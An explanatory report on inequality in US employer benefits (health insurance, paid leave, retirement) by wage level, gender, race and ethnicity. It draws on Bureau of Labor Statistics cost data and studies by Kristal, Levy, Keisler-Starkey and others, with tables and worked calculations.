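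### Why low-paid jobs have few benefits

Workers may want a larger share of their pay in benefits as they become better off, which economists call an income effect, and the tax saving on insurance also rises with pay. Pierce suggested that this income effect contributed to the loss of benefits among low-wage workers in the 1980s and 1990s, and Hamermesh considered the evidence for it very strong. But the survey records what employers spend, not what workers want, and weaker bargaining power would produce the same pattern. Lack of demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most employees accept health insurance when an employer offers it, and low-wage workers are far less likely to have access to it, according to KFF's *How Employers Support Lower-Waged Workers' Access to Health Insurance Options* (2026).

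Tax law limits how far employers can favor their highly paid staff. A company with a 401(k) plan must compare contributions for highly paid employees with those for everyone else each year, and similar rules apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, though employers can still treat full-time and part-time workers differently. Paid leave has no such rule, which may be why it varies more within firms than health and retirement benefits do. But differences within firms make up a smaller share of the total variance in leave than in wages, so the cost of running several plans and concern about fairness probably also limit differences within firms.

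These rules help low-paid workers whose colleagues are well paid. A data entry clerk at a firm that also employs aerospace engineers is likely to get better insurance than one at a firm that employs only clerks. Ouimet and Tate tested this by comparing workers in the same occupation and industry, adjusting for wages. Health benefits were about 23 percent higher when the firm had highly paid workers in an unrelated division. The increase was at least as large in low-wage jobs as in high-wage ones, which is evidence against the explanation that such firms simply hire more productive people.

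The same rules also make low-paid workers more expensive to employ at firms with generous plans. Ouimet and Tate found that higher health benefits made departures more likely to exceed hires among low-wage workers, while the opposite was true of high-wage workers. Better-run firms might have both better benefits and different turnover, so Ouimet and Tate used only the variation in benefits that came from what other employers paid near the firm's headquarters. The result suggests that equal treatment within firms can increase inequality between them if employers respond by replacing low-paid staff with contractors or machines.

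Contracting out avoids the problem because a janitor employed by a cleaning company is no longer in the same benefit plan as the client's engineers. Large firms have increasingly subcontracted janitorial, food service and delivery work, and have used more temporary and part-time staff. In June 2026, part-time workers in private industry earned 55 cents in hourly wages for each dollar full-time workers earned, and 30 cents in hourly benefits for each dollar of benefits full-time workers received, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The employer cost survey probably understates the effect of these changes because it excludes the self-employed, including drivers who lose all their benefits when they become independent contractors.

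Unions press for benefits that cover everyone. Kristal and colleagues found that union decline and looser employment practices partly account for the faster growth of benefit inequality. Their evidence is a statistical association across workplaces and years. Employers that weakened unions may also have adopted new machines or faced import competition, so the effect of union decline is hard to separate from that of technology.

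Another possible cause is the minimum wage. An employer who wants to reduce labor costs cannot cut pay below the minimum, but can cut leave or drop a health plan. This may help explain why workers near the minimum have so few benefits. The minimum wage is a weaker explanation for the losses of the 1980s, because the federal minimum stayed at $3.35 from 1981 until 1990 while prices rose, so it constrained employers less.

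### Does counting health insurance narrow the gap?

Some economists draw the opposite conclusion from the same survey. Insurance costs an employer about the same for a receptionist as for an executive, so it adds a larger percentage to the receptionist's pay. In *Earnings Inequality*, a Mercatus Center study, Warshawsky (2016) argued that rising premiums could therefore increase wage inequality even if inequality in total compensation stayed the same.

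Suppose two workers receive $20 and $80 an hour in compensation, including $2 each in health insurance. Their wages are $18 and $78. If compensation rises by half for both while the cost of insurance triples to $6, their wages become $24 and $114. The higher-paid worker still receives four times as much compensation, but the wage ratio has risen from 4.3 to 4.75.

Warshawsky found that earnings rose 46 percent at the 30th percentile and 52 percent at the 99th between 1996 and 2008, while compensation rose 52 and 54 percent. Between 1992 and 2010, however, compensation rose 69 percent at the 30th percentile and 82 percent at the 99th. Rising insurance costs offset some, but far from all, of the growth in earnings inequality over that longer period.

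Warshawsky omits the lowest-paid 30 percent of jobs from these comparisons because, he says, many belong to students, semi-retired people and part-time workers. He notes that 30 percent of workers earned less than $12,244 in 2006, but that is annual pay, and the survey ranks jobs by hourly pay. The survey's 30th percentile was $12.05 an hour in 2008, or about $25,000 for a full-time year. The cutoff therefore excludes a lot of full-time work, including many of the jobs most likely to lack insurance.

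The table uses the Bureau's figures for private industry in March 2026 to show the effect of leaving out workers without coverage. The second row is calculated as if employers spent $6.31 an hour on health insurance for every worker, the average near the 90th percentile. The third row uses actual average spending, counting workers without coverage as zero.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th ÷ 10th | 90th ÷ median |
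|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | $14.88 | $24.15 | $60.39 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| Wages plus equal insurance for all | $21.19 | $30.46 | $66.70 | 3.15 | 2.19 |
| Wages plus actual insurance spending | $15.58 | $27.51 | $66.70 | 4.28 | 2.42 |

Counting employer spending on insurance widens the gap between top and bottom, because employers spend nine times as much on it near the 90th percentile as near the 10th, while wages are only four times as high. If everyone had the same insurance, counting it would greatly narrow the gap. It does narrow the gap between the median and the 90th percentile, where coverage is more equal. Warshawsky's argument therefore holds for workers with similar coverage, but not for the lowest-paid jobs.

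Warshawsky also tried to estimate how much rising health costs reduce earnings growth. Each extra percentage point in insurance's share of compensation went with earnings growth about 0.23 percentage points lower per year. The calculation adjusts only for unemployment. Insurance takes its largest share of compensation in the middle of the distribution, so anything else that held back middle-income pay, including computers that replaced routine work, could produce the same result.

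His criticisms of Monaco and Pierce have some merit. They compared 2007, a business-cycle peak, with 2014, when the recovery was weak, which probably exaggerates the losses of low-paid workers. They also counted paid leave as a benefit, whereas most earnings statistics include it in pay. Counting leave as wages would narrow the gap between wage inequality and compensation inequality, but total compensation would be just as unequal.

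Burkhauser and Simon (2010), in *Measuring the Impact of Health Insurance on Levels and Trends in Inequality*, studied household income rather than jobs. For 1995 to 2008, they added the average cost of health insurance to the incomes of people who had it. Counting employer insurance reduced inequality in every year, though its effect on the trend was hard to discern. Counting Medicare and Medicaid too eliminated almost all of the increase in inequality over the period.

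This doesn't contradict the employer records. A cashier without a plan at work may have coverage through a spouse, and Burkhauser and Simon count that insurance as part of the household's resources. Medicare and Medicaid, which go mostly to people who are retired or poor, can make up for a job with no benefits, but they don't reduce the gap in what employers provide. Burkhauser and Simon's results are therefore a better guide to living standards, but the employer survey better shows what different jobs pay.

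### Costs and access by wage level in 2026

The table gives hourly costs in private industry in March 2026 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th ÷ 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $14.88 | $24.15 | $60.39 | 4.1 |
| Paid leave | $0.48 | $2.24 | $8.04 | 16.8 |
| Insurance | $0.72 | $3.51 | $6.77 | 9.4 |
| Retirement and savings | $0.10 | $0.82 | $4.20 | 42.0 |
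| Supplemental pay | $0.31 | $1.31 | $4.14 | 13.4 |
| Legally required benefits | $1.57 | $2.75 | $6.16 | 3.9 |
| Total compensation | $18.06 | $34.78 | $89.70 | 5.0 |

Near the 10th percentile, employers spend more on legally required benefits than on leave, insurance and retirement combined. They spend an average of 70 cents an hour on health insurance. A health plan for one person costs an employer about $3.60 per hour of full-time work, so the average implies that most of these workers have no coverage from their own employer.

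Without legally required benefits, compensation near the 90th percentile was 5.1 times compensation near the 10th, down from 6.1 times in 2014. Some of this decline may arise because the two sets of figures define percentiles differently. Voluntary benefits still added about 0.18 log points to the wage gap, compared with 0.20 in 2014.

Low-paid government workers have much better benefits than low-paid private workers. Near the 10th percentile of state and local government pay, employers spent $3.86 an hour on insurance and $2.20 on retirement, more than private employers spent at the median. The Bureau warns against direct comparisons because the two sectors employ people in different kinds of work, but the figures show that low wages don't always come with poor benefits.

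In March 2026, 72 percent of private-sector workers had access to a retirement plan, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026). Access to health insurance depends heavily on wages. The Bureau's *Lower-wage workers less likely than other workers to have medical care benefits* (2020) reports that in March 2019, only 24 percent of workers in the lowest-paid tenth could get a medical plan through their employer, compared with 94 percent in the highest-paid tenth. These groups are based on the average wage in an occupation, so each includes some workers whose own wages fall outside its range.

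Low-paid and high-paid workers differ far more in their access to employer medical plans than in the share of the premium their employers pay. Among workers with a plan, employers paid 76 percent of the cost of single coverage for the lowest-paid tenth and 80 percent for the highest-paid tenth in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Coverage in employer medical care plans among workers in different wage groups*.

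Health insurance is again becoming more expensive relative to wages. Employers' health insurance costs rose 5.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while wages rose 3.4 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. If employers recover the extra cost through smaller raises, workers near the median will lose a larger share of their pay than workers near the top, because health insurance costs equal 14 percent of wages at the median and 10 percent near the 90th percentile.

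## Surveys and linked records: which workers have coverage

Employer records show which jobs come with benefits. To track which workers had pension and health coverage from 1980 to 2015, Kristal and colleagues used the household survey, limiting their analysis to people who worked at least 20 hours a week for at least 26 weeks of the year. Women caught up with men in pension coverage and came closer in health coverage, largely because men's coverage fell so much. Black and Hispanic workers fell further behind white workers.

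### Coverage from 1980 to 2015

Men's health coverage fell from 80 to 60 percent and women's from 66 to 54 percent. Women's coverage therefore rose from 82 to 90 percent of men's, but it would have dropped to 68 percent if men had kept their 1980 coverage. Pension coverage fell from 62 to 39 percent among men and from 51 to 39 percent among women, so the gender gap closed only because men lost more coverage. Women were also moving into better jobs over the same years, and might otherwise have lost as much coverage as men did.

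The table gives one group's coverage as a percentage of the other's.

| | Pension, 1980 | Pension, 2000 | Pension, 2015 | Health, 1980 | Health, 2000 | Health, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 82 | 96 | 99 | 82 | 87 | 90 |
| Black to white men | 86 | 80 | 81 | 91 | 86 | 88 |
| Hispanic to white men | 74 | 50 | 60 | 87 | 65 | 73 |
| Black to white women | 102 | 85 | 86 | 103 | 102 | 97 |
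| Hispanic to white women | 85 | 66 | 67 | 96 | 80 | 80 |

Racial and ethnic gaps in coverage stopped widening by 2000, except in Black women's health coverage. This was partly because white workers were losing coverage too, mostly in pensions. By 2015, 44 percent of white workers had a pension plan through their employer, compared with 36 percent of Black workers and 28 percent of Hispanic workers. For health insurance, the figures were 60, 55 and 46 percent.

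Changes in the survey make the size of these losses uncertain. Levy (2021) points out in *Black/White Gaps for Men and Women in Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance* that new questions in the 1999 and 2013 surveys raised the number of people counted as having health insurance. The true fall in health coverage may therefore be larger. The survey may overstate the fall in pension coverage, from 52 percent in 2003 to 39 percent in 2015. Employers reported that access to retirement plans in the private sector rose from 65 percent in 2010 to 72 percent in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Retirement Benefits in the Private Sector* (2026). Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the trend if the groups make similar mistakes when they answer.

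### Offers, eligibility and take-up

Workers can lack a health plan from their employer for different reasons. The employer may not offer one to anybody, the worker may have too few hours or too little time in the job to qualify, or the worker may turn the plan down. Coverage is therefore the product of three rates:

coverage = share whose employer offers a plan × share of those who are eligible × share of eligible workers who enroll.

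The last of these is called take-up. *Gender and Employer-Sponsored Insurance* (Keisler-Starkey 2021), a Census Bureau paper that uses the 2019 household survey, attributes most of the difference in coverage between married men and women to take-up. Among married people with jobs, 84.8 percent of men and 83.2 percent of women had an employer that offered a plan. Of these, 96.7 percent of the men and 93.2 percent of the women were eligible. Among those eligible, 79.5 percent of men and 71.8 percent of women enrolled. Multiplying the three rates gives coverage of 65 percent for men and 56 percent for women. Take-up contributes nearly two-thirds of that gap, measured in log points.

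Yet married men and women were about equally likely to have job-based insurance of some kind, probably because many wives were on their husbands' plans. Unmarried men and women did not differ significantly in whether their employer offered a plan or whether they held one. Much of women's apparent disadvantage in health coverage thus reflects how couples arrange their insurance. This still affects compensation, because when a wife joins her husband's plan, her employer saves the cost of insuring her and his employer may pay more. Some women may also take jobs without insurance because they already have it, so marriage may explain part of the gap in offers too.

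Marriage doesn't explain everything. After adjusting for occupation, industry, education and other characteristics, Keisler-Starkey found lower take-up among unmarried women than among unmarried men.

The comparison between Black and white workers depends even more on sex. Levy combined eight surveys from 1988 to 2017, covering about 179,000 employees aged 25 to 54. Black men were 6.2 percentage points less likely than white men to have a health plan from their own employer, while Black women were 6.4 points more likely than white women to have one. If men and women had been pooled, the gap would have been only 0.4 points. The table divides the gaps among the three stages.

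| Contribution to the Black–white gap, in percentage points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employer offers a plan | −3.6 | +0.8 |
| Worker is eligible | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Worker enrolls | −1.1 | +4.2 |
| Total | −6.2 | +6.4 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding and because the stages interact.)

Black women's take-up is probably higher partly because a smaller share of them are married, so fewer can turn down their own employer's plan for a husband's. When Levy counted insurance from any source, white workers of both sexes were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to have it.

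Black men's disadvantage comes mainly from working for employers that offer no plan. Black workers are more likely than white workers to have jobs in government and at large firms, which usually provide insurance, and the gap would be larger if they were not. Adjusting for education alone reduces the gap among men by a few points, but after also adjusting for firm size and sector, it is about 10 points. Levy suggests that antidiscrimination law may have steered Black workers toward large employers, because the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act have never applied to the smallest firms.

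Hispanic workers' lower coverage also seems to arise because employers offer it to them less often. In 2001, coverage among Hispanic full-time workers was 21 percentage points lower than among white men and 15 points lower than among white women, according to Dushi and Honig (2005), in *Offers or Take-up*. Race and ethnicity still affected whether workers were offered coverage after adjusting for job characteristics, family circumstances and whether workers were born abroad, but had no significant effect on whether workers accepted it.

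If technology reduces the number of workers employers need in jobs that come with insurance, the effect appears in who is offered coverage and who is eligible for it. Technology could therefore be one cause of Black and Hispanic men's lower coverage, along with trade, union decline and discrimination in hiring. It is a much less likely cause of the gap between husbands and wives.

Levy expected that adding health insurance to wages would slightly narrow the measured Black–white gap among men, because Black men were about 87 percent as likely as white men to have coverage but earned about 30 percent less. This assumes that a plan is worth the same to everyone who has one. Kristal and colleagues' dollar estimates, which include pensions and paid leave, suggest that adding benefits widens the gap.

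### Paid family and medical leave

The American Time Use Survey, a household survey of how people spend their days, included extra questions about leave in 2011 and 2017–18. In the later round, 54.4 percent of non-Hispanic white workers reported access to paid family and medical leave (Goodman, Richardson and Dow 2022, *Racial and Ethnic Inequities in Paid Family and Medical Leave*). *Understanding Equity in Paid Family and Medical Leave Programs* (Boyens, Smalligan and colleagues 2024) reports shares from the same research of about 46 percent for Asian workers, 42 percent for Black workers and 31 percent for Hispanic workers. Access improved slightly between the two rounds, but the racial and ethnic pattern stayed the same.

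Gaps are smaller for paid leave of any kind, including vacation. In 2017–18, 66.3 percent of white workers, 62.6 percent of Black workers and 49.9 percent of Hispanic workers had access to some, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The white figure again includes white Hispanic workers, so the Black–white gap looks smaller than it would in Goodman and colleagues' categories. Access was almost the same for women (65.0 percent) and men (66.8 percent). Since 2011, access had risen by about 6 percentage points among both white and Hispanic workers and by 1.7 points among Black workers. The Bureau's 90 percent confidence interval for the Black increase was −2.4 to 5.8 points, so Black workers may have gained nothing or nearly as much as the other two groups.

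Goodman and colleagues concluded that job characteristics account for only a little of the difference. The gaps were widest among private-sector and nonunion workers, and they remained significant after adjustments for demographic and job characteristics. Bartel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in a *Monthly Labor Review* article on racial and ethnic gaps in paid leave, found a somewhat different result using the 2011 round. After they adjusted for education, age, family situation and immigrant status, as well as hours, industry, occupation, union membership, sector and region, Hispanic workers were still 9 percentage points less likely than white workers to have paid parental leave, but the Black–white difference was no longer significant.

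The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The 9-point result from Bartel and colleagues is for parental leave, only one of the kinds of leave they examined, and it comes from a survey of about 6,400 workers. A sample that small could miss a real Black–white gap of several points. The adjustment for occupation also removes from the estimates any disadvantage that arises because employers keep Black or Hispanic workers out of better jobs. Neither study could compare workers at the same firm.

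Workers also report more paid leave than employers do. In 2011, about 40 percent of workers said they could take paid parental leave, but in 2017 employers reported that only 15 percent of workers had a specific family leave benefit. Many workers were presumably counting sick days or vacation they could use after a birth. By March 2023, the share with a specific family leave benefit had risen to 27 percent.

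Access to unpaid leave is much more equal because federal law sets the conditions for it. According to Boyens and colleagues, 58 percent of white workers, 57 percent of Black workers and 52 percent of Hispanic workers were eligible in 2018. California's paid leave program seems to have made leave more equal too. Rossin-Slater, Ruhm and Waldfogel, whose work Bartel and colleagues summarize, estimated that the program raised the share of Black mothers on maternity leave by 10.6 percentage points from 2 percent, and the share of Hispanic mothers by 6.2 points from 4 percent, though the estimates are imprecise. But a public program doesn't remove the gap by itself. In *Racial/Ethnic Inequities in Paid Parental Leave Access*, Goodman, Williams and Dow (2021) surveyed 908 mothers in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that Black and Hispanic women had less access to paid leave than white women,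 even counting leave from the government.

### Retirement saving within the same plan

In a traditional pension, the employer's contribution does not depend on any choice the worker makes beyond joining. Only 18 percent of workers participated in one in 2025, according to the Pension Rights Center's *How many American workers participate in workplace retirement plans?* (2026). Most plans are now accounts such as 401(k)s, in which workers decide how much to save and the employer usually matches part of what they save.

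Suppose an employer adds 50 cents for each dollar a worker saves, up to 6 percent of pay. Two colleagues each earn $50,000 a year in the same job. One saves 6 percent and receives $1,500 from the employer, while the other saves 2 percent and receives $500. The household survey records both as having coverage, and the employer cost survey records only the average for their job.

In *Who Benefits from Retirement Saving Incentives in the U.S.?*, Choukhmane, Colmenares and colleagues (2024) linked three kinds of records. They took race and ethnicity from the American Community Survey, contributions and withdrawals from tax records, and matching formulas from the plan descriptions that employers file with the government. The main sample has about 1.7 million people, all with an employer that sponsors a retirement plan.

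White workers in these firms saved an average of 4.2 percent of their salary, compared with 2.6 percent for Hispanic workers and 2.4 percent for Black workers. Employer matching widened the Black–white gap from 1.8 to 2.5 percent of salary and the Hispanic–white gap from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. Differences in age and income accounted for about half of the combined gaps, since higher earners save a larger share of their pay.

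Choukhmane and colleagues then compared people at the same employer who also had similar pay, education, occupation and tenure and lived in the same county. The gap in combined worker and employer contributions was still nearly 1 percent of salary between Black and white workers, and about 0.5 percent between Hispanic and white workers. On a salary of $50,000, those gaps are almost $500 and about $250 a year. Most of the remaining difference came from how much participants saved, and little came from whether workers joined the plan.

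Changes in the mix of jobs cannot directly explain this gap in benefits. Better matching formulas for white employees don't explain it either, because each employer in the sample used one formula for its whole staff. The study had to leave out employers with several formulas, so it can't rule out that some of them favor one group. Family money is a more likely cause. Workers whose parents were in the top fifth by income saved 3.9 percent of salary, compared with 2.0 percent for those whose parents were in the bottom fifth. Earlier research found that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to support their parents financially and less likely to receive help from them.

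Black savers also made early withdrawals more often, with 23 percent doing so each year, compared with 15 percent of Hispanic savers and 12 percent of white savers. These withdrawals can bring a tax penalty and end the money's tax advantage. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that if employers and the government distributed the same subsidies in proportion to earnings, regardless of what workers save, the racial gaps in wealth in these accounts would shrink by about a third.

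Earlier studies based on representative surveys mostly found no racial difference in saving after adjusting for income, partly because their samples were small. The 2013 Survey of Consumer Finances, a leading survey of household wealth, had only 167 Black and 94 Hispanic respondents who reported access to a workplace retirement plan, while the linked records have more than 18,000 of each in an average year. Workers also make mistakes about their own plans. When Dushi and Iams (2010) checked survey answers against tax records, they found that 24 percent of private-sector respondents had wrongly reported whether they contributed.

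### Coverage since 2015

The Affordable Care Act's main provisions, which took effect in 2014, did little to change the racial pattern in employer health coverage. Levy (2026), in *Black-White Gaps in Employer-Sponsored Health Insurance*, extended the series to 2023 and found that Black men were still much less likely than white men to have a plan from their own employer, mainly because fewer of their employers offered one. Black women were still more likely than white women to have one, mainly because more of them enrolled.

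This is not surprising, because the law expanded insurance mostly through Medicaid and subsidized individual plans. The penalty for employers that don't offer coverage applies only to larger firms, most of which already had a plan. Black men at small firms without insurance therefore gained new ways to get it, but not a better benefit from their employer. Comparisons of coverage before and after 2014 also need care, because the survey's new health questions first applied to coverage in 2013, just before the law's main provisions began.

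The law's effect on insurance from all sources was larger but incomplete. Uninsured rates rose slightly from 2017 to 2019, and Latino people remained two to three times as likely as white people to lack insurance, according to *Health Coverage Rates Vary Widely Across — and Within — Racial and Ethnic Groups* (2024).

Women may have paid for some of their employer coverage through lower wages. Cowan and Schwab (2016), as described by Keisler-Starkey, found a wider gender wage gap at firms that offer health insurance than at firms that don't, possibly because women cost more to insure on average. Lennon (2019) also found larger wage gaps where employers offered insurance, in the years between the announcement of the employer mandate in 2010 and its planned start in 2014. If this interpretation is right, women can be covered at the same rate as men and still earn less because of that coverage.

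Retirement coverage by race also looks much as it did in 2015. In a 2022 report, AARP, which represents older Americans, estimated that 64 percent of Latino and 53 percent of Black private-sector workers had no access to a plan at work, compared with 45 percent of Asian and 42 percent of white workers. Black workers were therefore about 81 percent as likely as white workers to have access, and Latino workers about 62 percent as likely, close to the 2015 ratios for pension coverage among men. Using the 2023 household survey, Blanchett, in *The Race/Ethnicity Gap in Retirement Plan Participation*, found that workers from underrepresented groups were less likely to have access to a plan and less likely to save in one, even after adjusting for income, education, occupation, industry and employer size.

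Education narrows the participation gap with white workers more for Black workers than for Hispanic workers. In 2023, more than 70 percent of both Black and white workers with graduate degrees participated in a plan, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute, while Hispanic workers with graduate degrees participated at a lower rate. Men's participation was only slightly higher than women's. The institute also found that overall participation had risen slightly since 2018.

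Workers and employers still give different accounts of how common workplace retirement plans are. In 2024, 42 percent of full-time private-sector workers reported having no access to one, and 50.5 percent received no employer match, according to PLANSPONSOR's *40.6M Full-Time US Workers Lack Access to Retirement Plan, per EIG*. Employers' reports for 2025 put the share without access at 28 percent, even with part-time workers included. Some workers probably don't know about a plan they could join. If this is more common among Black and Hispanic workers, surveys of workers exaggerate the gap in access, although workers who don't know about a plan still miss any employer match it offers.

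## Estimates of benefit costs by gender, race and ethnicity, 1982–2015

Kristal and colleagues matched employers' cost records to individual workers to estimate how much employers spend on each group's benefits, which coverage figures don't show. They found that in 2015 Black and Hispanic workers were further behind white workers in benefits than in wages. Women were as far behind men in benefits as in wages, though for nearly two decades before then the gap had been slightly narrower in benefits.

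### How the matching works

Kristal and colleagues began with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' confidential job records for March of each year, which researchers can use only at the Bureau. They divided the jobs by wage decile in each of eight industrial sectors, which makes 80 cells a year. For each cell they calculated the average shares of total compensation that employers paid as wages and as voluntary benefits. They then estimated benefits for each household survey respondent in the same cell as

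weekly benefits = weekly wage × benefit share ÷ wage share.

Suppose a worker earns $500 a week in a cell where voluntary benefits make up 12 percent of compensation and wages 80 percent. Legally required benefits make up the other 8 percent. The estimate is 500 × 12 ÷ 80, or $75 a week. Another worker earns $1,000 a week in a cell with shares of 25 and 68 percent, which gives about $368. The first worker earns half as much as the second but receives only about 20 percent as much in benefits. (The paper describes the division the other way round, which would give the first worker $3,333 a week in benefits. This is presumably a slip in the wording.)

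The same result follows from

benefit ratio = wage ratio × (first worker's benefits per dollar of wages ÷ second worker's).

The first worker gets 15 cents in benefits per dollar of wages and the second about 37 cents, so the benefit ratio is 0.50 × 0.15 ÷ 0.368, or 0.20. If both worked in the same cell, the benefit ratio would equal the wage ratio. A group's benefit gap can therefore be wider than its wage gap only if its members work in cells with fewer benefits per dollar of wages. These are mostly low-wage cells, where many jobs have no benefits. In 2015, employers paid something toward health insurance in 36 percent of jobs near the 10th percentile of wages, 61 percent near the 20th and almost all jobs near the 90th.

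The estimates are for the same workers as the coverage figures. Leaving out people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week narrows the gender gaps in wages and benefits by about 2 percentage points but does not affect the racial and ethnic gaps.

### Wage and benefit gaps, 1982 and 2015

The table gives the ratio of one group's median weekly amount to the other's, in cents per dollar.

| | Wages, 1982 | Wages, 2015 | Benefits, 1982 | Benefits, 2015 |
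|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 59 | 76 | 54 | 76 |
| Black to white men | 69 | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| Black to white women | 94 | 79 | 98 | 74 |
| Hispanic to white men | 69 | 63 | 61 | 48 |
| Hispanic to white women | 85 | 69 | 79 | 54 |

Black women had the largest reversal. In 1982 they were closer to white women in benefits than in wages, but by 2015 they were further behind in benefits than in wages. Black men's wage ratio did not change, but their benefit ratio fell by 3 cents. For Hispanic men, the benefit gap widened about twice as much as the wage gap.

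Comparisons within each sex don't show how far Black and Hispanic women are behind white men. In 2015, white women earned 75 cents for each dollar white men earned and received 73 cents in benefits for each dollar of benefits white men received. Multiplying these ratios by those of Black and Hispanic women to white women shows that, relative to white men, Black women earned about 59 cents and received 54 cents in benefits, while Hispanic women earned about 52 cents and received 39.

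Counting benefits widens the overall pay gap most for Hispanic workers. In 2015, wages made up about 73 percent of wages and voluntary benefits combined. Using that share, adding benefits lowers the ratio from 63 to 59 cents for Hispanic men and from 69 to 65 for Hispanic women. The ratio falls less for Black workers, from 69 to 67 cents for men and from 79 to 78 for women. These figures are rough because they apply the average split between wages and benefits to medians.

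Immigrants made up 56 percent of the Hispanic workers in the sample, but they account for a fairly small part of the gap with white workers. US-born Hispanic men earned 69 percent as much as white men and received 59 percent as much in benefits. US-born Hispanic women earned 75 percent as much as white women and received 65 percent as much in benefits. Excluding immigrants narrows the benefit gap from 52 to 41 percent among men and from 46 to 35 percent among women. Immigration may matter more for the trend, but there is no separate series for US-born workers from 1982 because the household survey has recorded birthplace only since 1993.

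From the 1980s through the 2000s, the gap between women and men narrowed faster in benefits than in wages. From the mid-1990s the benefit gap was somewhat smaller than the wage gap, but by 2015 this difference had disappeared, and among white workers the benefit gap was slightly larger. Kristal and colleagues smoothed the yearly figures, and the ends of a smoothed series depend on fewer years of data, so it is hard to tell whether the difference really disappeared.

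According to the paper's closing sentence, the gender gap fell faster in wages than in benefits, but the charts and the abstract by Kristal and colleagues show that it fell faster in benefits. Kristal and colleagues attribute the different trends to women moving into better jobs while Black and Hispanic women increasingly held jobs with few benefits.

### Health insurance, paid leave and pensions

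The next table gives the 2015 ratios for the three main benefits, again in cents per dollar.

| | Wages | Health insurance | Paid leave | Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 76 | 82 | 76 | 67 |
| Black to white men | 69 | 73 | 58 | 45 |
| Black to white women | 79 | 82 | 72 | 59 |
| Hispanic to white men | 63 | 58 | 44 | 33 |
| Hispanic to white women | 69 | 64 | 54 | 40 |

Pensions are the most unequal benefit in every comparison, and health insurance is the least unequal. The gap between Black and white workers was smaller in health insurance than in wages, so leave and pensions explain why the gap in total benefits was wider than the wage gap. This fits Levy's expectation that counting health insurance alone would slightly narrow the Black–white gap among men.

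Among workers with coverage, health insurance adds a larger percentage to low pay than to high pay. In 2019, premiums equaled 13.8 percent of compensation for white families with employer coverage, 19.2 percent for Black families and 19.8 percent for Hispanic families, according to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living. Hispanic workers are still further behind in health insurance than in wages because so many have no plan at work.

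Women's relatively good result also depends on health insurance. Employers spent much less on pensions for women than for men, even though about the same share of each had a pension plan. Pension spending rises steeply with wages, and women's wages were lower.

### Differences within a cell

The method gives everyone in a cell the same estimated benefits per dollar of wages, so it misses any gap within the cell. If employers spent $264 a week on benefits for a man and $216 for a woman in the same cell with the same wage, she would receive 82 cents in benefits for every dollar he received, but the estimates would show no gap.

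Kristal and colleagues acknowledged that the method is crude and tested it on health insurance, for which the household survey has its own estimate of employers' contributions. Wage decile, sector and year accounted for about 47 percent of the variance in those contributions among workers with coverage. Adding occupation raised the figure only to 48 percent. For recent years, which have more data, they also tried narrower industry categories and got the same results.

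The 47 percent probably overstates how well the cells work. Some of it reflects only the sharp rise in health insurance costs over the period, which has no bearing on gaps between workers in the same year. The contributions are also Census Bureau estimates rather than employers' own figures. They come from a model built on a 1977 survey, as Janicki, O'Hara and Zawacki (2013) explain in *Comparing Methods for Imputing Employer Health Insurance Contributions*. The model uses workers' earnings and industry, among other characteristics, so wage deciles and sectors were bound to predict its results to some extent. The test also leaves out pensions, paid leave and everyone without health coverage.

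Women's work in sectors with good benefits explains Kristal and colleagues' result more directly than a preference for benefits does. They suggest that women may prefer benefits more strongly than men do, partly because women are more averse to risk. With this method, such a preference could affect the estimates only if it led women into different sectors or wage deciles.

### Which way the estimates could be wrong

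Several differences within cells could make the true gender gap in benefits wider than the estimate. Married women turn down their own employer's health plan more often than married men do, and part-time workers, who are more often women, tend to get fewer benefits per dollar of wages. The true gap could also be narrower than the estimate, because the employer survey omits paid parental leave and because Kristal (2017) found that women were more likely than comparable men to receive health insurance and a pension, even in the same workplace and occupation. These biases partly offset one another, and the wage and benefit ratios for 2015 are identical, so the estimates don't show whether the gender gap that year was wider in wages or in benefits.

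The cells don't distinguish large firms, where Black workers are overrepresented, from small ones, so the method may assign Black workers too little in health benefits. Coverage through a spouse's employer can also distort racial comparisons, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Nonwage Compensation* (2013). Black women take up their own employers' coverage at higher rates, so employers spend more on them than the method assumes.

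The pension estimates have the opposite bias, because employers that match their workers' savings contribute less for Black and Hispanic workers. At employers with a retirement plan, the median white worker receives more than double the match that the median Black or Hispanic worker receives, according to Choukhmane and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from pay, which the cells capture. The match accounts for 0.7 points of the overall Black–white gap in contributions of 2.5 percent of salary. If it accounts for the same share of the gap of nearly 1 percent among similar coworkers, the difference in the match is a little under 0.3 percent of salary. Correcting for this would lower Black men's pension ratio of 45 cents by only 2 or 3 cents.

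Differences between employers could cause a larger bias. Ouimet and Tate found that benefits depend heavily on which firm a person works for. If Black and Hispanic workers tend to work for less generous firms than white workers with the same wages in the same sector, the method understates both gaps. There is some evidence of this for Hispanic workers, since employers offered them health insurance less often even after Dushi and Honig adjusted for job characteristics.

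The employer survey excludes federal employees, but this has a small effect because only 2 to 3 percent of workers have federal jobs. Most federal employees are men, and Black workers hold a disproportionate share of federal jobs, so including them would probably widen the gender gap and narrow the racial one.

### Checks against other health insurance data

In the household survey for 2015, Black men were 88 percent as likely as white men to have a health plan from their employer, but by the matching method, they received only 73 percent as much in health benefits. For both figures to be right, employers would have to spend 83 cents on each covered Black man for every dollar they spend on a covered white man. The table compares these implied ratios with two sets of estimates for 2010 from Janicki and colleagues, one from the Census Bureau's model, which is based on 1977 data, and the other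 from a 2010 survey of what employers paid.

| Employer spending per covered worker, cents per dollar | Implied by the matching method, 2015 | Model from 1977 data, for 2010 | Model from 2010 employer survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 91 | 78 | 94 |
| Black to white | 83 (men), 85 (women) | 83 | 96 |
| Hispanic to white | 79 (men), 80 (women) | 101 | 98 |

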